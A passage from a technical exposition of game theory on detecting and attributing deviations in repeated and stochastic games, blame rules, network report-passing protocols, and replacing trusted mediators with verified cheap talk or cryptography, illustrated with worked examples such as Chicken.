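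With the betting test above, Player 2 can choose R nine times in a row before the alarm. If q = 0.1, the game ends within those nine rounds with probability 0.61, so deviating raises Player 2's expected payoff from 0.5 to 0.61. If q = 0.001, that probability is below 0.01, and Player 2 almost certainly ends up with nothing. The players can therefore make the probability of quitting in each round small enough that a test will probably reveal a substantial deviation before the game ends. The longer wait doesn't reduce their payoffs, because payoffs in these games don't depend on when the game ends.

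Player 1 might also deviate by never quitting, if continuing for ever gave Player 1 a payoff above 1/2. When quitting is supposed to be rare, Player 2 can detect this only slowly from frequencies, so the players add a deadline. With q = 0.001, a compliant Player 1 will have quit within 4,603 rounds with probability 99%. If Player 1 hasn't quit by then, Player 2 switches to a punishment strategy. When Player 1 is compliant, this causes a false alarm in 1% of games.

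*Absorbing Blackwell Games* uses this combination of a frequency test and a deadline to construct ε-equilibria, following a 1989 article by Vrieze and Thuijsman. It cites a 1999 article by Solan for examples of suitable tests.

### Deviations that frequencies do not reveal

A frequency test works if the suggested probabilities stay roughly the same and the payoffs depend on frequencies. In Vieille's proof for two-player stochastic games with long-run average payoffs, the probabilities depend almost entirely on the current state, so the players can check each other's frequencies. *Equilibrium in Two-Player Stochastic Games with Shift-Invariant Payoffs* (Flesch and Solan, 2022) allows any bounded and measurable payoff that stays the same when we remove the first rounds of play. With such payoffs, the players may need probabilities that keep changing with the history, and a deviation can change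 the payoffs without changing the long-run frequencies.

For example, suppose Player 2 gets a higher payoff if L occurs infinitely often, and the suggestion is to choose L with probability 1/t² in round t. The expected total number of Ls is then about 1.6, so L will occur only finitely often with probability 1. Player 2 can get the higher payoff by instead choosing L in rounds 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, and the frequency of L will still fall to 0, as it does under the suggestion.

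No finite record can prove that L will occur infinitely often, so the players can instead test a stricter rule, such as that L never occurs after round 1,000. A compliant player breaks this rule with probability below 0.001, and any violation is visible as soon as it happens. If Player 2 never breaks the rule, L occurs only finitely often, so Player 2 does not get the higher payoff.

Flesch and Solan generalise this idea. As play continues under the suggestion, the players can become almost certain which payoffs they will eventually receive. Flesch and Solan therefore pick a history after which compliance leads to one particular pair of payoffs with probability above 1 − μ, where μ is small. The players start in the state where that history ends and act as if it had already happened, which they can do because the first rounds don't affect the payoffs. They also agree on a set of infinite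 plays that all give these payoffs and together have probability at least 1 − μ. They choose the set so that they can detect any play outside it after finitely many rounds, and they then start punishing. If play never leaves the set, a deviator gets exactly their payoff from the chosen pair.

A player might also try to move the game to different states, much as Player 2 above tries to make the game end on R. To prevent this, each player calculates in every round the probability that the opponent's actual action would have moved the game out of the current group of states, given the player's own probabilities. The player keeps a running total of these probabilities and starts punishing if it exceeds √μ.

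If both players comply, the expected total equals the probability that play leaves the group, which is at most μ. The total is never negative, so by Markov's inequality it reaches √μ with probability at most √μ. For μ = 0.0001, the players punish when the total exceeds 0.01, and the probability of a false alarm is at most 1%. If an opponent repeatedly takes an action that carries a risk of 0.001, the punishment starts after the 11th time, when the probability that play has left the group is only about 1.1%. The suggested strategies exclude actions that carry a large risk in a single round, so if a player takes one, the other can punish at once.

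These tests limit the total probability of a false alarm and deter every kind of deviation. They can do both because the payoffs don't depend on any finite number of rounds, so a deviator gains nothing from a late alarm as long as the game hasn't moved to other states. With discounting, every round before the alarm would affect the payoffs. The proof shows that a suitable set of plays exists but gives no general method for finding one, so it doesn't provide a test players could readily use.

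## Working out which player deviated

In a two-player game, a player who has complied knows that any deviation was the other player's. With three or more players, a player who has complied may know that someone deviated but not who did.

Suppose three partners each decide in every round whether to work. Working costs a partner 1 and adds 1.5 to the firm's revenue, which the partners split equally. If all three work, each gets 1.5 − 1 = 0.5. If one shirks, everyone's share falls to 1, so the shirker gets 1 and the other two get 0. When partners see only their own share, the two who worked can infer that somebody shirked, but neither can tell which of the other two partners it was. Bouyer (2017), in *Games on graphs with a public signal monitoring*, gives the example of wireless devices that observe the total load on a network but not what each device transmits.

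The same problem can arise when everyone sees every action, if the suggestion involves chance. Suppose Players 1 and 2 are each told to press a button independently with probability 0.1, while Player 3 watches. If they comply, both press with probability 0.01. When Player 3 sees both press, one of them may have pressed on purpose while the other pressed by chance, but Player 3 can't tell which.

A test that detects a deviation sometimes also identifies who deviated. Capitaine and colleagues test each player's record separately, so every alarm is tied to a particular player. This doesn't help when the suspicious event depends on what several players do together, such as two players pressing at once.

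### A rule for assigning blame

Alon, Gunby and colleagues (2022), in *Identifying the Deviator*, prove that players can usually find the deviator even in such cases. Their theorem concerns a *goal*, which is a set of infinite plays that the suggested profile should produce, and a *blame rule*, which names one player for each play outside the goal. Suppose there are n players and that play reaches the goal with probability above 1 − δ if everyone complies. Then some blame rule has the following property. Whichever single player deviates, and however they do it, the probability that play misses the goal and the rule names somebody else is at most

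2√((n − 1)δ).

For three players, this bound is about 0.28 when δ = 0.01 and about 0.028 when δ = 0.0001, so cutting it to a tenth requires making accidental misses a hundred times rarer.

The bound limits how often a deviator can both spoil the goal and escape blame, which is what matters for incentives. It doesn't guarantee that the rule is usually right when it names someone, because any name is wrong if everyone complies and play misses the goal by bad luck.

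No rule can do much better in general, as the button example shows. Suppose the goal is that Players 1 and 2 do not both press. If they comply, they miss this goal with probability 0.01. If the rule blames Player 1 when both press, Player 2 can press for certain, and Player 1 is then wrongly blamed with probability 0.1. If the rule blames Player 2 instead, Player 1 can do the same. The error is therefore at least √δ.

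If compliant players reach the goal with probability 1, however, there is a rule that almost surely never blames the wrong player. Alon and colleagues construct one for two players who take turns tossing a fair coin. A marker moves one step right for heads and one step left for tails, and if both players toss fairly, it is certain to come back past its starting point eventually. If it never does, counting heads may not reveal who cheated, because a cheat can choose heads when the marker is about to come back and tails when it is far away.

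A cheat who balances heads and tails in this way has to keep the marker closer to its start than chance would. A fair toss increases the square of the marker's distance from a fixed point by 1 on average, so the cheat's moves must be the ones that reduce it. The rule first tests for an excess of heads and then checks whose moves reduce the squared distance.

This rule needs the infinite record. After N tosses, the general theorem gives a bound on the error probability that is proportional to 1/N^(1/4), so the players need 10,000 times as many tosses to reduce the bound to a tenth of its value.

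### Why such a rule exists

Suppose first that an observer knows how each player would deviate but not which of them did. For each play outside the goal, the observer works out a factor ℓᵢ for each player i, which is how many times more likely the play is if i deviates than if everyone complies. The observer blames the player with the largest factor.

Now suppose that Player 1 deviated, and let E be the set of plays for which the observer wrongly blames Player 2. On these plays ℓ₁ is at most ℓ₂, so ℓ₁² is at most ℓ₁ℓ₂. The product ℓ₁ℓ₂ is the factor by which the two deviations together would make a play likelier. Write P(E) for the probability of E when everyone complies, P₁(E) when Player 1 deviates and P₁₂(E) when both do. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then gives

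P₁(E)² ≤ P₁₂(E) × P(E) ≤ P(E).

The probability of wrongly blaming Player 2 is therefore at most √P(E). In the button example, the event "both press" becomes 10 times as likely if either player presses for certain, and 100 times as likely, and so certain, if both do. The bound is √0.01 = 0.1, which is exactly the error found above. Adding up the errors for all n − 1 innocent players and applying the same inequality again gives a total of at most √((n − 1)δ).

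A real observer doesn't know how each player would deviate, so Alon and colleagues imagine a contest in which an adversary picks the deviator and the deviation, and the observer picks whom to blame. The observer has a good reply to any strategy the adversary might use. By von Neumann's minimax theorem, the observer therefore has a single randomised blame rule that does equally well against every deviation.

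The factor of 2 comes from removing the randomness. The final rule always blames the player whom the randomised rule is most likely to blame. If that player is innocent, the randomised rule blames an innocent player with probability at least 1/2, so the error at most doubles.

The proof shows that a rule exists but does not give a practical way to find it. It also assumes that only one player deviates. Alon and colleagues do not know whether a rule can reliably avoid blaming innocent players when several others deviate together.

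### The price of misplaced blame

Flesch and Solan use the theorem to construct ε-equilibria in repeated games whose payoffs don't depend on any finite number of rounds. As in their two-player proof in the previous section, the players first act out a history after which the eventual payoffs are almost certain if everyone complies. With probability above 1 − δ, these payoffs lie within δ of a fixed list c, in which each player i's payoff cᵢ is at least their minmax value minus δ.

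The goal is the set of plays that give payoffs within δ of c, trimmed slightly so that any miss shows after finitely many rounds. The trimming raises the probability that compliant players miss the goal to at most 2δ. Once play has left the goal, the others hold the blamed player to the minmax value plus δ. With 2δ in place of δ, the theorem limits the probability of misplaced blame to

B = 2√((n − 1) × 2δ).

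Suppose payoffs lie between −1 and 1. Player i gets at least cᵢ − 6δ by complying. If player i deviates, they get at most cᵢ + δ if play stays within the goal and at most cᵢ + 2δ if the others punish them. But with probability up to B, the others punish somebody else, which may give player i up to 2 more. Deviating therefore yields at most cᵢ + 2δ + 2B, so the incentive gap is at most 8δ + 2B. With three players, this bound is 8δ + 8√δ.

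| δ | Misplaced blame (B) | Incentive gap | Gap if blame were always right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.4 | 0.88 | 0.08 |
| 0.0001 | 0.04 | 0.081 | 0.0008 |
| 0.000001 | 0.004 | 0.008 | 0.000008 |

A gap of 0.88 is nearly half the range of payoffs, even though compliant players miss the goal at most 2% of the time. Almost all of the gap comes from blaming the wrong player. Such mistakes don't widen the outcome gap in the same way, because compliant players receive payoffs within 6δ of c. Players in these games can make δ as small as they like by acting out a longer history first.

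Flesch and Solan use the blame rule to prove that an ε-equilibrium exists in stochastic games from some history onwards, but the error is larger there. A player may try to steer play towards states in which punishment would be weak, so the players also keep the running totals described in the previous section. Checking these totals raises the probability of an accidental miss from about δ to as much as (n + 1)√δ. Applying the blame theorem then involves another square root, which leaves an error of up to 2nδ^(1/4). With three players and payoffs between 0 and 1, 5δ + 16δ^(1/4) must be below ε for the proof to work. For an ε of 0.1, δ must therefore be below about 1.5 billionths.

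### Punishing everyone

Players don't need to know who deviated if they can make everyone worse off. In the partnership, all three can stop working permanently once anyone's share drops. Nobody working is an equilibrium of a single round, because working takes 1 from a partner's payoff and adds only 0.5 to their share. Each partner then gets 0 instead of 0.5. A shirker gains 0.5 once and loses 0.5 in every later round, so the threat deters shirking if β is at least 1/2.

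Collective punishment also avoids the square root. Suppose the players in Flesch and Solan's construction responded to a miss by switching to an equilibrium that gives no player i more than cᵢ. A player i who deviated would then get at most cᵢ + δ, and the incentive gap would be at most 7δ. When δ = 0.01, this bound is 0.07 instead of 0.88.

*The Nash-Threat Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Private Monitoring* (Sugaya, 2012) uses this approach for players who see only noisy private signals and report to one another. If two players send reports that would rarely occur together, nobody can tell which of them is more suspicious, and both then face a long repetition of a one-shot equilibrium. This construction supports payoffs above those of the one-shot equilibrium if players are patient, payoffs can vary player by player, and somebody's signals can statistically distinguish each player's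 actions.

The method fails if some player likes the bad equilibrium at least as much as the suggestion, as Rowena does in Aumann's example. Players may then look for a harsher response that hurts all the suspects at once, such as setting every dial to 100 in the thermostat example. Bouyer's method for finding equilibria tracks every player who could have caused what the players saw, and searches for a response under which no suspect gains.

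Sometimes no such response exists. Suppose the partners always keep working and can punish only by changing how they divide the revenue. Cutting Player 2's share raises somebody else's, so they can't cut all three shares at once. If Player 1 can't tell whether Player 2 or Player 3 shirked, punishing one may reward the other. Even when collective punishment is possible, every false alarm harms all the players.

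### Revealing the previous round's recommendations

A mediator can remove the uncertainty when players see one another's actions but not one another's lotteries. In Flesch and Solan's construction for stochastic games, the mediator runs each player's lottery and privately recommends the resulting action to that player. One round later, the mediator reveals all the recommendations to everyone. The players compare them with the actions they saw and can immediately tell whether anyone disobeyed, and who.

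The mediator must wait until the players have acted before revealing the coin results. A player who knew in advance that an opponent's coin had landed heads could exploit this, and the lottery would serve no purpose.

With this arrangement, a player can gain at most 2δ by disobeying. At every history, the suggested lotteries form an equilibrium of an imaginary one-shot game whose payoffs are within δ of the minmax values that would apply in the next round. A player therefore can't use a forbidden action to reach a much stronger position, and this approximation adds at most δ to the gain. The other δ arises because the punishers may hold the deviator only to within δ of the minmax value. Nobody has to guess who deviated, so the bound contains no square root, and the construction works in every stochastic game with bounded and measurable payoffs.

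This method requires a mediator who stays for the whole game and whom everybody trusts. A mediator who misreported last round's recommendations could frame an innocent player. The next section covers when messages among the players can replace the mediator. The method also fails if the actions are hidden. In the partnership, the recommendation is always to work, so announcing it afterwards doesn't reveal who shirked.

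### Passing reports through a network

Players who see different things may be able to identify the deviator by combining what they know. *Communication in Repeated Network Games with Imperfect Monitoring* (Laclau, 2012) studies players whose payoffs depend only on their own actions and those of their neighbours in a network. The players observe their own payoffs and can send messages to everyone.

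Suppose five partners stand in a circle and each shares revenue only with the two beside them. If Player 1's payoff drops, the suspects are Players 2 and 5. Player 3 is a neighbour of Player 2 but not of Player 5, so Player 3's payoff drops too if Player 2 shirked and stays the same if Player 5 did. In a circle of four, Players 1 and 3 have the same two neighbours, so Player 3's report would not help identify which of them shirked.

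Laclau proves that patient players can sustain all feasible payoffs above their minmax values, whatever the payoff function, if and only if no two players have the same neighbours. The theorem assumes that payoffs can vary player by player and that any deviation changes each neighbour's payoff. Every network in which all players are neighbours fails the condition, including the original three-player partnership. Collective punishment can still support full effort in the partnership, but it doesn't work for some other payoff functions on the same network because punishing one suspect rewards another.

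Witnesses may also lie. Laclau's strategies require deviators to confess, and a majority rule then prevents a single false report from hiding who deviated. If a player has only one neighbour, the others may be unable to tell whether that neighbour's report of a deviation is true. In that case they punish both the accuser and the accused, which is possible because no player is a neighbour of both.

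In *A Folk Theorem for Indefinitely Repeated Network Games* (Benso, 2025), players can observe and message only their neighbours. News of a deviation must therefore pass through players who might suppress or alter it. If three players stand in a line, Player 3 learns about Player 1 only from Player 2 and cannot check what Player 2 reports.

The network must be *2-connected*, which means that removing any one player leaves the others connected. Any two players then lie on a common ring, so news can travel between them by two routes, and a single liar can interfere with only one of those routes.

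Benso's protocol uses random numbers to prove that a player lied. Every message contains a fresh random number, called the sender's key, which only the sender's neighbours receive. A neighbour who knows that an accusation is false passes on the key that came with it. A distant player who hears the accusation from one direction and receives a matching key from the other knows that the accuser lied. If no matching key arrives and the accuser repeats the accusation often enough, the player believes it. Senders have to give several neighbours the same message at once, so that somebody can catch a lie.

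At least one more player learns the deviator's name in each block of messages. If the longest ring in the network has m players, everyone knows after at most

L = 1 + (m − 3)(2m − 3)

rounds. This is 6 rounds for a ring of four and 120 for a ring of ten. Meanwhile, the players keep to the agreed path, and then they all start punishing in the same round. Punishers later receive a reward, as in Fudenberg and Maskin's scheme.

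The delay means players must be more patient. Suppose each player gets 3 per round by complying, up to 4 by deviating, and 1 under permanent punishment. A deviator can collect 4 for L + 1 rounds before the punishment starts, so βᴸ⁺¹ must be at least 1/3. The discount factor β must be at least about 0.855 for a ring of four and 0.991 for a ring of ten, compared with 1/3 when everyone sees the deviation immediately.

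Benso proves that when players are patient, the network is 2-connected and payoffs can vary player by player, every feasible combination of payoffs strictly above the minmax values can be achieved in an exact equilibrium. The equilibrium is *perfect Bayesian*, a counterpart of subgame perfection for players who don't observe everything. If the network isn't 2-connected, the result fails for some payoff functions.

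The protocol tolerates any number of deviations over time but only one deviator in each round. Benso conjectures that handling k deviators at once would require a 2k-connected network, in which every pair of players lies on k otherwise separate rings. According to *Deviator Detection under Imperfect Monitoring* (2017), no algorithm can always determine whether the deviator's identity can become common knowledge in more general games where players are also unsure about the state of play. The problem becomes solvable if players are mainly unsure about one another's actions and their uncertainty about the state stays finite.

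## Replacing a trusted adviser with messages that the players check

A mediator who sends private recommendations can also help players who meet only once. The usual example is Chicken, a game in which two drivers head towards each other. Each driver can swerve (C) or keep going (D):

| | Player 2 plays C | Player 2 plays D |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 plays C** | 4, 4 | 1, 5 |
| **Player 1 plays D** | 5, 1 | 0, 0 |

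In two of the equilibria, one driver plays D and gets 5 while the other plays C and gets 1. In the third, each driver plays C or D with equal probability and gets 2.5 on average. If the drivers toss a coin to decide who plays D, each gets 3 on average.

A mediator can do better by picking (C, C), (C, D) or (D, C), each with probability 1/3, and telling each driver only their own action. A driver who hears D knows the other heard C, so complying earns 5, the highest payoff in the table. A driver who hears C knows the other is equally likely to have heard C or D, so playing C is worth (4 + 1)/2 = 2.5 and playing D is worth (5 + 0)/2 = 2.5. Neither driver gains by disobeying, and each gets 3⅓ on average.

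Robert Aumann introduced this kind of equilibrium in 1974. A *correlated equilibrium* is a probability distribution P over combinations of actions such that no player who hears only their own part can gain by doing something else. For every player i, recommended action aᵢ and alternative a′ᵢ, it requires

Σ P(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ) [uᵢ(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ) − uᵢ(a′ᵢ, a₋ᵢ)] ≥ 0,

where the sum runs over the other players' actions a₋ᵢ. A Nash equilibrium is the special case in which the recommendations are independent of one another.

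Even a mediator cannot get both drivers to play C every time. A driver who hears C gains 1 by switching to D if the other also heard C, and loses 1 if the other heard D. Mutual C therefore can't be more likely than either outcome with a single D, so the drivers' expected payoffs can't add up to more than 6⅔.

The recommendations must also stay private. A driver who found out that both had heard C would switch to D and get 5. Two players who simply talk can't keep recommendations private, because both know every message. They can only agree on a Nash equilibrium, perhaps chosen by tossing a coin, so in Chicken their payoffs add up to at most 6. To do without the mediator, the players must pick an outcome at random so that each learns only their own part.

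### Picking an outcome without knowing it

With three or more players, each can hold a different piece of the information. *Unmediated Communication in Games with Complete and Incomplete Information* (Gerardi, 2000) describes a procedure in which two players pick an outcome and a third learns only which action to take. To apply it to Chicken, suppose Player 3 is one of the drivers and Players 1 and 2 are helping. The possible outcomes are CC, CD and DC, where the first letter is Player 3's action.

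1. Player 1 secretly shuffles the outcomes, say into the order CD, DC, CC. Player 1 also secretly gives each a random label, say X for CD, Y for CC and Z for DC.
2. Player 1 sends Player 2 the shuffled list of labels, which is X, Z, Y.
3. Player 2 secretly picks a place in the list, say the second, and sends Player 3 the label there, Z.
4. Player 1 sends Player 3 a key, in which X and Y mean C and Z means D. Player 3 therefore plays D.

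Player 1 doesn't know which place Player 2 picked, and Player 2 doesn't know what the labels mean. If the label had been X or Y, Player 3 would have known to play C but not what the other driver would do, exactly as if a mediator had advised them. The other driver can learn their own action through a similar exchange.

A helper can spoil this procedure by lying. If Player 1 sends a key in which every label means C, Player 3 will swerve for certain. So the players must check the messages without revealing the outcome.

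One way is to prepare several copies of the procedure, pick one at random to use, and open the messages in all the others. If the opened messages don't match, or if somebody walks out, everyone switches to a bad equilibrium. With N copies, a player who falsifies one of them goes unnoticed with probability μ = 1/N. Suppose the player is promised v, gets at most b by cheating unnoticed, and gets w in the bad equilibrium. Cheating then gains at most

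μb + (1 − μ)w − v.

For a driver in Chicken, b = 5, v = 3⅓ and w = 1. With only two copies, cheating yields at most 3, which is less than v, so this kind of cheating never benefits the driver. If the bad equilibrium were no worse than the promise (w = v), the gain could be as large as μ(b − v), which is about 0.017 with 100 copies. A severe punishment therefore removes the incentive gap, while a weak one leaves a gap that shrinks as the players check more copies.

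### Protocols for three or more players

In *Fair Distribution Protocols or How the Players Replace Fortune* (1992), Bárány proved that four or more players can replace the mediator. As Gerardi explains, two players send each message to a third, who compares the two versions. If they differ, the receiver stops the procedure and reports cheating. The players then verify the record of past messages, find out who deviated and hold that player to the minmax value. They punish a receiver who falsely reports cheating in the same way.

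Both the incentive gap and the outcome gap are 0 if the mediator's probabilities are rational numbers. The players pick from a finite list in which every entry is equally likely, so an outcome with probability 2/5, for example, takes up two places in a list of five. The players can approximate irrational probabilities as closely as they like by using a long enough list.

Ben-Porath pointed out two weaknesses in Bárány's threat. Minmax punishment need not be an equilibrium of the base game, so the punishers may not want to carry it out. A receiver who notices a mismatch may also prefer not to report it.

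Ben-Porath's own result, in *Correlation without Mediation* (1998), gives a *sequential equilibrium*, in which players act optimally after every message, including messages that nobody was supposed to send. The mediator's plan must give each player more than they would get in their worst Nash equilibrium. A player who departs from the procedure would therefore do worse than under the plan if the others switched to that player's worst equilibrium, and the switch is credible for the same reason as in Friedman's construction.

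Each player must also have two different Nash equilibrium payoffs. Benoit and Krishna used the same condition to reward and punish players at the end of a finitely repeated game. Chicken meets both conditions, because each driver gets 1, 2.5 or 5 in the three equilibria and 3⅓ under the mediator's plan. In Ben-Porath's result, the incentive gap is 0 and only the outcome gap is approximate. The players implement the plan "virtually", which means the outcome probabilities can come as close as they like to the mediator's without matching them.

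A later protocol by Ben-Porath, which Gerardi also describes, works for three or more players who may have private information. It needs an equilibrium of the base game that is worse for every player than the mediator's plan. Because switching to that equilibrium hurts everyone, the players can punish a cheater without knowing who it was. But the protocol can't support a plan that gives some player less than every equilibrium of the base game does.

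Gerardi avoids the need for punishment when there are at least five players. Three players send each message to a fourth, who follows the majority. A single liar can't change what the receiver believes, so a player gains nothing by lying. This makes every correlated equilibrium with rational probabilities an exact sequential equilibrium of the game with messages, no matter how low a player's payoff is.

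### Two players and encryption

Two players have no third party to compare messages with. In 2000, Dodis, Halevi and Rabin, in *A Cryptographic Solution to a Game Theoretic Problem*, showed that they can use encryption instead. Their protocol relies on a type of encryption that lets anyone turn an encrypted message into a new, unrecognisable encryption of the same message without being able to read it. In Chicken, it works as follows:

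1. Player 1 shuffles the three pairs of actions, encrypts the two actions in each pair separately, and sends Player 2 the list.
2. Player 2 picks one pair, re-encrypts Player 1's action in it, and sends that action back.
3. Player 1 decrypts it and learns what to play, but can't tell which pair it came from.
4. Player 1 reveals Player 2's action in every pair, together with the random numbers used to encrypt it. Player 2 reads the action in the chosen pair and checks it by encrypting it again and comparing the result with the original list.

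In the last step, Player 1 reveals two Cs and a D in shuffled order. If Player 2's action is C, it could come from either of two pairs, and Player 2 can't tell which. So from Player 2's point of view, Player 1 is equally likely to play C or D.

Player 1 must also prove that the list in step 1 is a shuffled version of the agreed pairs, and Player 2 must prove that the item in step 2 came from that list. They use cryptographic proofs that don't reveal the shuffle or the choice. The players can combine messages so that the whole exchange takes only five.

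If a player fails a check or quits, the other plays the minmax punishment. This threat is enough because a two-player correlated equilibrium gives each player at least their minmax value. A player could always ignore the advice and choose a best response to the opponent's overall mix of actions, which is worth at least that much. If cheating goes unnoticed with probability μ, the gain from it is therefore at most μ(b − v), as in the example with copies.

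Player 1 learns what to play before Player 2 does and could walk out at that point. After hearing C, Player 1 expects 2.5 from continuing and at most 1 from walking out. More generally, the recommended action is a best response to what the player now believes about the opponent, and a best response to any belief yields an expected payoff of at least the minmax value. So the threat still deters a player from walking out after a disappointing recommendation.

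The remaining incentive gap comes from the encryption. If Player 2 had unlimited computing power, they could read the list in step 1 and always pick the pair that gives them a payoff of 5 instead of 3⅓. With ordinary computing power, they could only guess the key. If this succeeds with probability one in a billion, the gap is less than two billionths. To allow for this gap, Dodis and colleagues define a *computational Nash equilibrium*, which considers only strategies that a player can compute in a reasonable time and permits a gain that becomes negligible as the keys get longer.

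Dodis and colleagues acknowledge that the punishment may be an empty threat, since it can hurt the punisher too. In Chicken the threat is credible, because the punisher plays D, the cheat's best response is C, and this pair of moves is an equilibrium in which the punisher gets 5.

*Sequential Rationality in Cryptographic Protocols* proposes a version of the protocol that avoids empty threats for some correlated equilibria. In *Limits on the Power of Cryptographic Cheap Talk*, Hubáček, Nielsen and Rosen prove that no version can avoid them for every two-player game.

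### How many players it takes

More players make it easier to catch a lie. Suppose the players hide a number by drawing a random straight line that crosses the vertical axis at that number, and each player receives one point on the line. One point reveals nothing about the number, and two points determine it. Now suppose that everyone announces their point and one player lies:

- **Four players** can correct the lie, because only the true line passes through three of the four points.
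- **Three players** can detect the lie, because the points no longer lie on one line. But any two of the points fit some line, so an honest player can't tell which of the others lied.
- **Two players** can't detect it at all, because any two points lie on a line.

This is why four players can manage without a punishment, three need one that works whoever lied, and two need cryptography.

*Lower Bounds on Implementing Robust and Resilient Mediators* (Abraham, Dolev and Halpern, 2008) extends these results to games in which players may have private information, up to k of them may collude, and up to t others may behave arbitrarily, perhaps because nobody knows what they want. The mediator's plan must already be *(k, t)-robust*. This means that no group of up to k players can all gain by deviating together, whatever the t others do, and that those t players can't lower the payoffs of the players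 who comply.

The plan must work even if the colluders can talk to one another, because adding messages to a game can also help deviators. Abraham and colleagues give an example in which Players 3 and 4 can each guess a secret bit that only Player 1 knows. A player gains 5 for a correct guess, loses 5 for a wrong one, and gains 1 for passing. Player 1's payoff equals Player 3's or Player 4's, with equal probability. Without communication, guessing yields 0 on average, so everyone passes. If the players can talk, Player 1 can tell Player 3 the bit, and both gain.

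The players can hide a number from k + t players by replacing the straight line with a random curve of degree k + t, which takes k + t + 1 points to determine. They can then correct k + t false points if there are more than 3k + 3t players. If a punishment deters the k colluders, the players only need to correct the t arbitrary errors and detect the rest, which takes more than 2k + 3t players. These are the first two thresholds in the table.

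| Number of players | What the players can achieve | If k = 1 and t = 0 | If k = 1 and t = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 3k + 3t | Exact, in a fixed number of rounds | 4 or more | 7 or more |
| More than 2k + 3t, up to 3k + 3t | Exact, with a punishment strategy but no fixed limit on the number of rounds | 3 | 6 |
| More than 2k + 2t, up to 2k + 3t | Approximate, if players can broadcast | None | 5 |
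| More than k + t, up to 2k + 2t | Approximate, with cryptography | 2 | 3 or 4 |

"Approximate" means players can gain at most ε by deviating, for any ε above 0 they choose. The case k = 1 and t = 0 is ordinary Nash equilibrium.

Suppose one player may be selfish and another may behave arbitrarily, so k = t = 1. Seven players can replace the mediator exactly without knowing one another's payoffs. Six can if they know the payoffs and have a *punishment strategy*, which here means a plan that, if any four players follow it, leaves the other two worse off than under the mediator's plan. Without a punishment strategy, six players who can only send private messages can't always reach even an approximate equilibrium.

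With five players, even a punishment strategy is not enough to replace the adviser if the players can only send private messages. A liar can tell different players different things, and the others can't always agree on what the liar said. Computer scientists call this the *Byzantine agreement* problem. Broadcasting solves it because everyone hears the same message. Cryptography also works with five players.

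With three or four players, the players need both cryptography and a public-key infrastructure, a trusted system for confirming whose signature is whose. They need this infrastructure whenever there are at most k + 3t players.

A punishment strategy also saves time when the players rely on cryptography. Without one, they can reveal information gradually so that nobody gets far enough ahead of the others to gain much by stopping. In the protocol that Abraham and colleagues describe, the expected number of rounds then grows in proportion to 1/ε, where ε is the permitted gain, so the protocol takes about ten times as long if ε is a tenth as large. With a punishment strategy, the expected time doesn't depend on ε.

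The impossibility results concern the worst case. For each range, Abraham and colleagues show that there is a game in which the players can't replace the mediator, but fewer players may be enough in other games.

### Why the messages can't have a known last round

For the case in the second row of the table, no fixed number of rounds is enough for every game. Abraham and colleagues prove this with a game in which three players each hold part of a secret bit. Everyone gets 1 if all three choose the correct bit. Otherwise, those who choose wrongly get −3 and the others get 2. Each player therefore wants to learn the secret but would prefer the others not to. As a punishment, the players can ignore the messages and all choose 0. A deviator who hasn't learnt the secret then gets at most −1/2 on average.

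If the messages must end by a known round, there is some round in which the last uninformed player learns the secret. Another player can send a false message in that round and still receive the true messages that the others send at the same time. The deviator then knows the secret, so the others have nothing left to withhold as punishment. A repeated game with a known last round has the same problem, because players can't punish a deviation in that round later.

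The players can avoid this by making the number of rounds random. Suppose each round reveals the secret with probability q and is otherwise a dummy, and the players learn which only after they have sent their messages. A player who withholds a message gets at most 2 if the round was real and at most −1/2 if it was a dummy. The expected payoff from withholding is therefore at most 2q − (1 − q)/2, which doesn't exceed the 1 from complying if q is at most 0.6. The protocol has no maximum length, but with q = 0.6 it takes fewer than two rounds on average.

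Ben-Porath published a three-player protocol in 2003 that ends after a fixed number of rounds. Abraham and colleagues conclude that the protocol can't work in general, although three players with a punishment strategy can replace the mediator by other means. Dodis and colleagues can use a fixed number of rounds because players in their games have no private information. In these games, a player's recommendation reveals something about what the opponent will do, but if the player quits the protocol early, the opponent can still change action. In the secret-bit game, a player who has learned the secret can't be made to forget it.

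### Punishers who would rather not punish

The definition of a punishment strategy in these results depends only on the payoffs of the players being punished. Mitsunaga, Manabe and Okamoto, in *Instablity of a punishment strategy in correlated equilibria*, give an example in which the punishers have a better response than carrying out the punishment. The game has five players, two of whom may collude, so it falls in the range where an exact result requires a punishment strategy. The fifth player's actions don't affect the other four, who get 5 each under the mediator's plan.

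Suppose Players 3 and 4 walk out while the players are exchanging messages, and announce which actions they will take. If Players 1 and 2 carry out the punishment, all four players get 3. But Players 1 and 2 can get 4 each by choosing another pair of actions, which gives Player 3 a payoff of 5 and Player 4 a payoff of 6. If Players 3 and 4 expect this response, Player 4 gains 1 by walking out and Player 3 loses nothing.

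In the paper's payoff table, if either punisher carries out the punishment, the other can't get more than 3 by doing something else, so punishing is a best response for each as long as they expect the other to do it. The example therefore doesn't show that a single punisher would refuse. The colluders rely on the punishers switching together, just as players in Benoit and Krishna's work on renegotiation may agree to forget a deviation. A joint switch is a reasonable worry in a setting that already allows some players to coordinate.

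Mitsunaga and colleagues propose a stricter definition. Whenever the colluders choose actions that could earn them more than the mediator's plan, punishing them must give each punisher at least as much as any other response. This removes the temptation in the example, but it also rules out many punishments, including any that leave the punishers worse off.

### When messages may arrive late

So far, a player who sends nothing has been easy to notice. But if messages can take any length of time to arrive, the others can't tell whether a silent player has quit or the message is still on its way. In *Implementing Mediators with Asynchronous Cheap Talk*, Abraham, Dolev and colleagues (2018) let each player leave a *will*, an instruction for which action to take if the conversation never finishes. Honest players put the punishment in their wills. It takes effect only if the conversation never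 finishes, so they never have to decide whether someone has quit.

Late messages increase the number of players required. An exact result requires more than 4k + 4t players without a punishment strategy, or more than 3k + 4t with a punishment strategy and wills. For k = t = 1, this means nine players without the punishment and eight with it, compared with seven and six when messages arrive on time. If the players accept a small error in both the outcomes and the incentives, seven are enough without a punishment, and six are enough if any two of them can punish the other four.

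But colluders may prefer the punishment once they have learnt enough. Abraham and colleagues show this with a game in which each player chooses 0, 1 or "pass". With two possible colluders and at least seven players, the payoffs are as follows:

- If three or more players pass, everyone gets 1.1.
- Otherwise, everyone gets 1 if all who don't pass choose 0, and 2 if they all choose 1.
- If some choose 0 and others choose 1, everyone gets 0.

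The mediator picks 0 or 1 at random and tells everyone to choose it, so each player expects 1.5. Passing is a punishment strategy because everyone gets only 1.1 if all the honest players respond to a walk-out by passing.

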